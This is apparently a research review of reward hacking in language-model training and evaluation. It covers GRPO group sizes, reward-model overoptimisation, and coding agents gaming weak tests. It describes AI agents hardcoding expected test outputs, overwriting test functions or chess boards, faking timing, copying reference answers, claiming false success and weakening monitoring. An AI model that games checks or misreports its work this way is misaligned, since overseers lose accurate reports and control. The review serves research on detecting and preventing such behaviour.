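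Suppose a model exploits a fault in the checking program in 1% of its rollouts and never solves the problem honestly. The exploit appears in 7.7% of groups of 8 and 47% of groups of 64. Eight groups of 8 contain as many rollouts as one group of 64 and are just as likely to include the exploit, but GRPO can give the exploit more weight in the larger group. The weight is at most 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64, and it would be √99, or about 9.9, with unlimited rollouts. For the same total number of rollouts, GRPO on average pushes the model towards the exploit about 2.6 times as hard with groups of 64 as with groups of 8.

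Most of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, the push is only about 13% stronger in the larger groups. The same arithmetic applies to a rare honest solution, so small groups slow the discovery of both exploits and honest solutions. An exploit also gets less weight if other rollouts in its group solve the problem honestly, since it is then one success among several.

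### Errors in small groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examine groups that contain both successes and failures, the only groups the model learns from. They weight each rollout by its reward minus the group mean, rᵢ − m, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time. A mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its success rate is at least 12.5%, and on average it is 17.6%. Because this exceeds the true rate, each rollout's weight is too low, and the model learns too little from correct answers. On easy problems the error goes the other way, and the model is punished too lightly for wrong answers.

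The bias disappears if the calculation includes groups where every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. In a group of eight failures, for example, GRPO leaves out the small penalty that each failure should get, which exactly offsets the error in the mixed groups. The bias therefore matters most if the trainer discards these groups and replaces them with mixed ones. Yang and colleagues correct it by adjusting the weights to a running estimate of how hard each problem is for the model. This improved accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, but they did not measure hacking. An exploit that works on a hard problem is also a rare success, so the uncorrected bias should hold it back too.

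A small group can even reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a response earns 0.5, and the model's average on that problem is 0.4. If the other three responses in a group of four earn 1, 1 and 0, the group's average is 0.625, and GRPO discourages a response that it should encourage. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) compared weights from small groups with weights based on 128 rollouts and found such sign flips most often in groups of 2 and 4. In one illustration, a response has a positive weight in a group of 8 and a negative weight in a group of 4. Sign flips can't happen if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, because a success is never below the average and a failure is never above it.

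To test whether sign flips do harm, Kim reversed some of the weights during training with groups of eight. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. The proposed remedy compares each response with the group's median, which a single unusually high reward affects less than the mean. On school mathematics problems, a small model reached 78.9% accuracy when trained with 2 rollouts per problem and 84.5% with 8. Using the median raised the result for 2 rollouts to 83.5%. These experiments also measured only accuracy.

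Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, study how GRPO rewards lucky guesses. If a model guesses every time on a multiple-choice question with four options, a group of 16 answers will contain four correct ones on average. If only one is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of √15, or 3.87, the same as it would give a rare piece of good reasoning. Their alternative gives every correct answer the same weight. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 36.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% under GRPO, but scored lower on one of the main tests with open answers (53.6% against 56.6%).

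Guessing would count as corner-cutting, but Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't show how often the model guessed. Their argument also needs qualifying, because wrong guesses get a negative weight, so training favours guessing only if it succeeds more often than the model's other attempts. If careful reasoning succeeds 10% of the time and guessing 25%, even a perfectly precise estimate will favour guessing. Larger groups won't fix this, because the cause is a reward that ignores how the model reached its answer.

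Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found a fault in how GRPO handles graded rewards. If three wrong answers earn −2 and a slightly better wrong answer earns −1, the mean is −1.75, and GRPO encourages the last answer because its reward is above the mean. CoRPO never lets the comparison value fall below the lowest reward for an acceptable answer. Models trained this way on coding did better on mathematics than those trained with GRPO, and models trained on mathematics did better on coding. These results measure how well learning carries over to other tasks, not how often models hack, though they may reflect less reliance on shortcuts.

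The choice of normalisation formula may matter less than these papers suggest. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using groups of eight and four variants of GRPO's normalisation. Hou compared the variants only on accuracy, and their averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Hou attributes the differences to chance, but the largest gap between two runs of the same variant was only 1.8 points. Two runs per variant are too few to tell whether the formula matters a little or not at all.

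The prompt made a much larger difference in Hou's experiments. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the untrained model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so more than 99% of groups would contain only failures. With three examples it answered 18.3% correctly, and about 80% of groups were useful for training. With a third prompt, which gave only the question, a step of 256 rollouts initially produced an average of 0.6 correct answers. One run reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%, probably because a handful of lucky early successes determined which behaviour each model went on to practise.

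Agents can also learn to neglect the particular problem when rewards vary little within a group of attempts. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose reasoning looks varied but is much the same whatever the problem. The paper attributes this to the reward giving little direction when all attempts at a problem score about the same. The parts of the training objective that keep the model's language varied and close to the original model's, regardless of the problem, then dominate. Training on the problems with the most varied rewards made the reasoning depend more on the problem and improved performance.

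Other researchers have varied the group size directly, but mostly looked at performance.

- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on mathematics. Larger groups learned more from each problem, though smaller ones were better when computing power was scarce.
- In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score on one task rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128.
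- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found almost no difference between 8, 12 and 16 rollouts, with final accuracies of 15.3% to 15.6%.
- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) varied the group size and also observed reward hacking, in the form of very short answers with little or no reasoning. But it linked the hacking to a weak penalty for drifting away from the original model, and not to the size of the group.

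### Predicting when hacking begins

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, varied the group size and measured hacking. They trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests had a known loophole. In most runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its program. In the others, it could pass by memorising the examples in the problem statement. Either exploit earned the same reward as a real solution. An automatic detector labelled each of the more than 19 million rollouts from 325 training runs as correct, hacking or other. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

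They report that reward hacking can start earlier with more rollouts per problem. They attribute this to larger groups being more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training then reinforces. They compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 rollouts, with ten runs of the larger model at each group size.

But larger groups also meant more data per step. With 16 problems per step, a group size of 16 produces 256 rollouts and a group size of 64 produces 1,024. If hacking began after half as many steps with the larger groups, the model would still have produced twice as many rollouts by then. The result shows that larger groups can cause hacking sooner within a given number of steps, but not that they cause more hacking for the same number of rollouts. To separate the effect of group size from that of data per step, an experimenter could compare 64 problems at a group size of 16 with 16 problems at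 a group size of 64.

The main purpose of *SimHack* is to predict the onset of hacking before an expensive run begins. For each problem, the simulator stores the current probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step, it samples simulated rollouts from these probabilities and weights them roughly as GRPO would. It then adjusts the probabilities for all problems, because learning to hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The strength of these effects comes from real training runs.

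Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and predicted the median onset for eight ways of training the large one. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the large model. The ten small runs took less computing time than three large ones. For one of the eight settings, with a low learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because hacking never became dominant and the last step was counted as the onset. Without that setting, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. So far, the simulator has predicted only the kinds of loopholes it was fitted to, on the same collection of problems.

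A model's initial rate of hacking did not predict well when hacking would take over. The order of the problems strongly affected the timing. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because it left the hard problems until the end, when honest successes were too rare to compete with exploits. This fits GRPO, which gives an exploit the most weight when nothing else in its group succeeds. Four orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. Accuracy without hacking before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

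### Reward models trained on few labels

When no program can check an answer, developers often use a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. This needs no further training, but it still favors responses that the reward model mistakenly overrates.

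*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines hacking as a fall in true quality after a peak, while the reward model's score keeps rising as n grows. In the paper's artificial example, the reward model ranks responses from 0 to 1, but true quality peaks at a rank of about 0.92 and falls to zero at the top. The table applies the paper's formula to several values of n.

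| Responses to choose from | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

A fall in true quality goes beyond the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen response is worse than its score suggests. If a reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, choosing from more responses would bring diminishing gains but would not make the result worse. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than those with slightly lower scores. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point as the number of responses, n, grows.

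To see whether this happens with reward models trained on real text, they used a large reward model as the standard of true quality. They had it label pairs of responses and trained much smaller reward models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 of these pairs. In half the cases they reversed 25% of the labels at random, to imitate disagreement between human judges. They repeated each training run four times, then used each small model to choose among responses to 800 prompts.

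Hacking was more apparent in reward models trained on fewer pairs, and more pronounced with reversed labels. It also occurred without any reversed labels, so best-of-n sampling can exploit a reward model trained on few comparisons even when every label is correct. With random reversals, the labels still favour better responses on average, but by half the margin.

But with more labels, the true quality of the choices sometimes fell as soon as n exceeded 1. Khalaf and colleagues don't count this as hacking, because their definition requires quality to rise first, but it is at least as bad for the user. In a few cases, quality stayed flat or fell and then rose again. They describe these patterns from graphs and don't report how often each occurred or how its size depended on the number of labels. The results suggest that scarce labels contribute to hacking, but don't show how many would be enough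 to prevent it.

Their remedy is to choose less aggressively, either by limiting n or by picking among the responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. In an artificial test where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen amount of randomness raised average true quality by about 10% once n reached about 50. Setting the right amount requires some true scores, for example from a larger reward model. If the small reward model is misleading across all responses, it is best to ignore its scores.

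### One training problem and false rewards

A model trained on a single problem can get better at other problems instead of only memorising the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on one carefully chosen problem. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about as much as after training on 1,200 problems. Accuracy kept rising even after the model had almost mastered the training problem. After much longer training, the model's reasoning on that problem became an unreadable mix of languages, though it still reached the right answer. Its answers to other problems remained readable and mostly as good as before.

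Much of the improvement came from presenting answers in the required format, and the gain beyond that was 8.6 points. This suggests that the single problem mainly brought out abilities the model already had, which takes far less information than teaching new ones. A small training set isn't always enough, however. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts about safe behaviour, and the researchers then increased the number to 1,000. One possible reason is that the model soon responded equally well every time, which left no differences within a group to learn from, but they didn't measure how often this happened. Neither experiment counted hacks, so they don't show how the number of training problems affects hacking.

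In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced correct rewards with false ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger version of the same model. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1 and random rewards by 21.4. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, often gained nothing from false rewards.

Random rewards favour no kind of answer on average, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a step in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the model and can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model often worked through problems by writing computer code that it did not run, and it did this more often after training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another possible explanation, that the model had already seen many of the benchmark's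 problems. It could complete more than half of them word for word from the first 60% of the text. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

False rewards therefore sometimes do no harm, but this reflects the model and the benchmark more than the safety of poor rewards. Hou trained an OLMo model with a reward for the format of its answers alone. It learned to use the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy gains in two runs were only 16% and 30% of the gain from correct rewards. The model clearly optimised a proxy at the expense of the goal. A larger group of rollouts wouldn't have helped, because the reward measured the wrong thing in every one. Hou at first accidentally evaluated the model with the same format reward, which made its accuracy appear to be nearly 100%.

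Random mistakes in an otherwise correct reward did much less damage. When Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the usual gain. With the same error rate, picking the best of 32 answers kept only 57% of the possible gain. A single false verdict can decide which of the 32 answers wins, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts. GRPO's normalisation does not fully cancel the average effect of the mistakes, although Hou argues that it does so exactly. In a large, evenly split group, reversing 10% of the verdicts lowers the average weight of a correct answer from 1 to 0.8. Larger training steps can make up for this uniform reduction, but not for mistakes that consistently favour one kind of wrong answer.

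## Coding agents scored on a limited set of tests

Developers often train and evaluate coding models by running the models' programs on tests that each pair an input with the correct output. A program may have to work on millions of inputs, but the tests cover only a few. Developers usually reuse the same tests for every attempt instead of picking new ones at random after the program is written.

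Suppose a program should return the larger of two whole numbers between 1 and 100, and the tests use the pairs (2, 5), (1, 3) and (4, 9). A program that always returns the second number passes all three tests but is wrong for about half of all pairs. A program that stores the answers for these three pairs and returns 0 for everything else also passes, but fails on every other input. An agent that can alter the recorded results can pass without a working program. The table compares how often such programs pass the three known tests with how often they pass tests on random pairs.

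| Program | Three known tests | Three random tests | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the second number | always | 13% | practically never |
| Looks up the three known answers | always | practically never | practically never |
| Correct unless the numbers are equal | always | 97% | 37% |
| Alters the recorded results | always | always | always |

Returning the second number may be an honest mistake that passes by accident, while the lookup table works only on the tests. Both get perfect scores only because there are so few tests. Interfering with the scoring works just as well against a thousand tests, so it needs a different remedy. Many studies count all three as reward hacking, so their totals don't show how much harm results from using a small number of tests.

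*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen language model team, uses "false positive" for a wrong program that passes and "false negative" for a correct program that fails. It treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness instead of benefiting from it by accident.

### Training on three tests or a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether training on few tests makes a model worse. Zhang used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed these original tests, while the other used an extended version of MBPP with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps.

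The training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests than with the generated ones, but the two versions of the model did almost equally well on new problems. The version trained on the generated tests led by 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. For two other small models, the difference also stayed within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. If anything, the comparison favoured the generated tests, because Zhang also used tests of this kind to score the new problems.

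Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases in which the first model had earned a reward for a program that failed the generated tests. About 48% of these programs were wrong. The others were not clearly wrong, partly because the generated tests also have faults. The share of rewards that went to such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. This suggests that wrong programs earned rewards from the original tests by accident, and that the model did not learn to exploit those tests.

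In this experiment, having few tests made the training score misleading but hardly affected what the model learned. The experiment used only short exercises and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at finding programs that fit the tests, and longer training would give them more opportunities to do so.

Zhang's result is somewhat surprising, because the errors of a fixed set of tests don't average out. In the toy example, a program that returns the second number earns the full reward on every attempt, so training never favours the correct program over it. If the developer drew three new pairs for each attempt, the correct program would still always earn the reward, but the wrong one would earn it only 13% of the time.

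*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers randomly reversed test results during training, so the errors changed from one attempt to the next. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that reversing up to 15% of the results for whole groups of attempts lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of them for individual attempts lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points. The experiments did not model persistent blind spots, so they provide little evidence about small, fixed sets of tests.

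Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checking programs and concluded that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to exploit the error. They describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty rewards. When any answer containing a certain word earned the reward, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. When a certain opening phrase earned it, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A similar fault that gave the reward only half the time did no such damage, because exploiting it gained the model too little. A weakness in the tests is therefore most dangerous if the model already triggers it fairly often and doing so earns more reward than honest attempts.

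Wrong programs also earn rewards in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 attempted software repairs that developers had used to train a coding agent because they passed the tests. In 19.4% of cases, the repaired program behaved differently from the reference solution on an input that the task described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 repairs to be wrong. When a second model also reviewed them, the estimate was 6.4% if both models had to judge a repair wrong and 10.5% if one was enough. No person checked the models' verdicts. Among the repairs judged wrong, some checked for the exact case used in the test and others were incomplete.

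*The Verification Horizon* reports a much higher rate of fitting, though for a looser category. An automated review found behaviour that suggested fitting to visible tests in 30% of a Qwen model's attempts at training tasks. These attempts passed the tests 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, possibly because the model resorted to fitting when a task was hard. Copying an existing solution was rarer, at 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72% of the time.

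The choice of tests may matter as much as their number. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compared training on 16 newly generated tests per problem with training on 16 existing ones. The new tests led to more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems. But the researchers selected the training problems separately for each set of tests and used different software to run the programs, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

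### Training under a lenient checker

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used one checking program for the reward and a stricter one only to audit the results. The lenient checker ran each submission in a way that let it interfere with the scoring. The strict checker ran the submission in isolation and compared its plain output with the correct answer. The researchers first trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on documents describing the test environment and its weaknesses, then trained them with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems.

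For all four models, the pass rate under the lenient checker rose above the rate under the strict one. Known ways of interfering with the scoring accounted for most of the gap. The instructions in this stage of training did not mention these methods, so the models must have relied on what they had learned from the documents.

The strict checker used the same test inputs as the lenient one, so a program with the expected answers written into it could pass both. Most of the programs that the strict checker accepted from the two Qwen models were of this kind. A strict checker can prevent interference, but it can't distinguish a general solution from one fitted to the tests unless it also uses new inputs.

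Hu and colleagues also tested whether exploits could spread to agents that had not trained on the faulty reward. They showed these agents ten submissions that one of the trained models had written for other tasks and that had passed the lenient checker. Claude Opus 4.7 then used an exploit in 85% of its own submissions, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Anyone who gives agents examples of successful work should therefore check how those examples succeeded, even if the agents never trained on a faulty reward.

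### Large programs and visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task had an average of 59 visible tests, which the agents could run, and 93 held-out tests. Most of the visible tests covered a single feature, while the held-out tests combined features without adding new requirements. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

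All the models came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. For each tenfold increase in program length, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length predicted the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21.

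A gap can arise even if an agent didn't game the tests. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature then succeeds 95% of the time, but a test that combines four succeeds only 81% of the time, a gap of 14 points. This effect could partly explain why weaker models had larger gaps.

Zhao and colleagues read some of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping function could not use columns from joined tables. This is closer to neglect than to gaming, since the agent could pass the visible tests without making the features work together.

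The clearest exploit was a supposed C compiler, which should translate programs written in the C language into a form a computer can run. The agent's 2,900-line program instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table, and it passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the agent's attempts chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A procedure that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to keep a cheat, even if the agent cheats only occasionally.

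An earlier version of the study tested this kind of search on ten optimisation problems. The agents improved their programs on a limited set of examples, and the researchers then scored the programs on a much larger one. In 47% of cases, the score improved on the limited set but not on the larger one. Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, but some may only reflect the optimiser's curse, because the search kept the best of many versions.

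### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the problem of telling cheating from honest mistakes by changing tests to contradict the written instructions. For the toy program, such a test would require the larger of 2 and 5 to be 6. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to alter the tests. A correct program would fail the changed tests, so every pass meant the agent had broken the instructions.

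When the researchers changed one expected answer in each task, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks that involved repairing large software projects, but only 2.9% of those that required one short program. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54% of the repair tasks. GPT-5 thus often followed the tests over the written instructions, though these figures don't show how often it would cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution can pass.

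The wording of the instructions greatly affected results on the short problems. With the loosest instructions and contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the tasks. The rate fell to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. The loosest instructions also told the agent to pass all the tests, so the high rate partly reflects conflicting orders, but GPT-5 still passed more than 85% of the tasks without that order. On the repair tasks, stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.

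Letting agents submit several times with feedback made cheating slightly more common. It raised the average pass rate on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the pass rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Letting agents end the task and ask for human help reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

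### Tasks with more steps

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on tasks that had both honest solutions and shortcuts. For example, an agent could read an answer left in the task's files, or invent the results of a step that the checker did not verify. Depending on the model, agents took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, while DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. Both started from the same base model, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples of good answers.

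The difference appeared in all four types of task, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But DeepSeek changed the whole later stage of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also can't show whether the number of tests or episodes behind the reward mattered.

Thaman also linked the tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and then rose sharply at five before levelling off. Thaman notes that the fifth step is the first that agents can't check themselves, because the grader uses hidden data or its own measurements. The jump may therefore have more to do with hidden grading than with the length of the task. It also rests on little data, since each model had only five chains at each length, and the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five is about five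 chains out of 65.

Difficulty had a more consistent effect. Thaman made the honest solutions harder, for example by adding data and allowing less time, but left the shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in text games with planted loopholes. A model that never cheats on easy tests may therefore cheat on harder work.

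### More tests, hidden tests and stricter checkers

More tests help most when they cover something the existing ones leave out. Zhao and colleagues gave agents additional visible tests that combined several features. In one database task, the gap between visible and held-out test scores fell from 35 points to 9, though this may be partly luck because there were only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points. The gap rose by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other programs. These mixed results suggest that more tests can't make up for an agent's inability to build a complicated program.

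Even a large set of tests can leave out a whole category of cases. Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed all of these and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

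*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) therefore proposes choosing tests by which faulty programs they reject, so that the set covers many different errors. In the toy example, a single test with two equal numbers always exposes the program that fails only when the numbers are equal, while a developer using random pairs needs 299 of them for a 95% chance of exposing it.

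Added tests can also reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), stricter tests for one problem cut false positives from 20.3% to 3.0%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.5%. Gupta and Joshi describe a way to weigh these errors. If the errors are random, the speed of learning depends on

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate),

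which is the difference between a correct and a wrong program's chance of earning the reward. For this problem, J falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78, so by this measure the stricter tests are no improvement.

This calculation gives both errors the same weight, which may understate the value of the stricter tests. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code generation by Rad and colleagues in which false positives did more damage than false negatives. With J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. A false positive that the model can learn to trigger is worse still. But if the tests reject every correct solution to a problem, the model can't learn an honest solution from that problem.

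Developers who ask language models to write additional tests should run each test on both the reference solution and the known wrong repair it is meant to block. When Rajan had a model write such tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result also rejected the reference solution. Some of the others accepted both the reference solution and the wrong repair, although another model had judged that they would block the repair.

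Hiding the tests prevents an agent from copying the answers into its program. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero. But agents also did worse on the original tasks, probably because tests help explain what a program should do. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on the original tasks recovered, but they could still fit their programs to the tests.

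An incorrect program can still pass hidden tests by accident. A program that returns the second number passes the same three tests whether or not its author has seen them. If a developer uses the same hidden tests throughout training, the model can also gradually learn to fit them, because it earns a reward whenever an attempt happens to pass.

Generating new random tests for every attempt would remove both advantages, except for errors too rare to appear often in the sample. As with a randomly drawn case, even a few tests can then give a fair reward on average. This requires a reliable way to calculate the correct answer for each new input. A developer who has a correct program can run it to get the answers, but for many large projects the tests are the only precise record of what the program should do.

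Stricter checkers are the main protection against interference. Thaman protected the files used for scoring, limited what agents could read, varied intermediate results and verified each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Most of these measures prevent agents from altering the scoring, finding leaked answers or skipping steps, but they do little about programs that fit a small set of tests.

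In *The Verification Horizon*, researchers removed poorly specified tasks from training and monitored how the model reached its solutions. Across three collections of software repair tasks, the share that the model solved by hacking then fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Together, these figures imply that the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the model had become worse.

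## Reports on frontier models and their evaluations

Developers and outside evaluators often find reward hacking while measuring something else, such as how well a new model writes software. Their observations cover the most capable models and realistic tasks, but developers seldom disclose how they calculated the rewards in training. To judge whether a small scoring sample contributed to the hacking, one has to ask whether what the agent did would also have worked on many new cases drawn at random after it had finished.

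### What the agents did

Some hacks work only because the agent can find out what the tests check. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post that collects such cases, Claude made the program seven times faster, but its further changes caused some tests of the calculations to fail. It then wrote the expected values for these tests into the program. Those values would be wrong for almost any other input, so a few new tests would have exposed the problem. Anthropic reported similar "special casing" on other coding problems in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks.

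Testing on random inputs did not stop OpenAI's o3 from cheating on a programming task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics chip. The scorer ran a reference solution and o3's program on randomly generated inputs, compared the answers and timed o3's program. In one attempt, o3 wrote a program that copied the reference solution's answers instead of calculating them, and later wrote one that altered the time measurement. Both tricks would have worked however many inputs the scorer used. In another experiment, researchers at Palisade asked several models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. Requiring the models to win more games would not have prevented this either.

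Looking up answers is harder to classify. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed transcripts of agents working on 40 security puzzles from a public collection called Cybench. It found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, one case for o3, and none for the other models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a much higher rate on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, and it classified 63% of the successful repairs as retrieved from a known solution. New tasks would prevent this even if there were only a few, while adding more public tasks would not, because an agent can look up the answer to whichever one it gets.

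Agents also mislead people when no test is involved. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of coding agents working for real users. It found high rates of false claims of success and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. A short horizon could encourage false claims of success, because a user may approve of the work at the end of a session and discover the fault a week later. A developer who trained on that approval would reward the false claim. But the transcripts don't show whether any developer trained these agents that way.

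In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, but this is not evidence about sample size.

### Why the rates differ so much

METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1 to 2% of its attempts across two collections of tasks. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. These figures come from different models on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the rate of hacking changed over time.

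The wording of a task might also matter, but small samples make this hard to measure. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's 2025 report on reward hacking, in which METR added different requests to the same prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
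| The result will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table is weak evidence that asking for the intended method makes hacking more likely. All the percentages are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 attempts per prompt. With so few attempts, a rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 points, and none of the additions made a reliable difference. The table does suggest that polite requests were not enough to stop the hacking.

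AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses larger samples. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, asks models to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about which systems and methods are allowed. AISI had a language model check the transcripts for actions that broke these rules, and found that every model tried to cheat. Its figures are probably too low because the checker can miss cases. The news site The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model.

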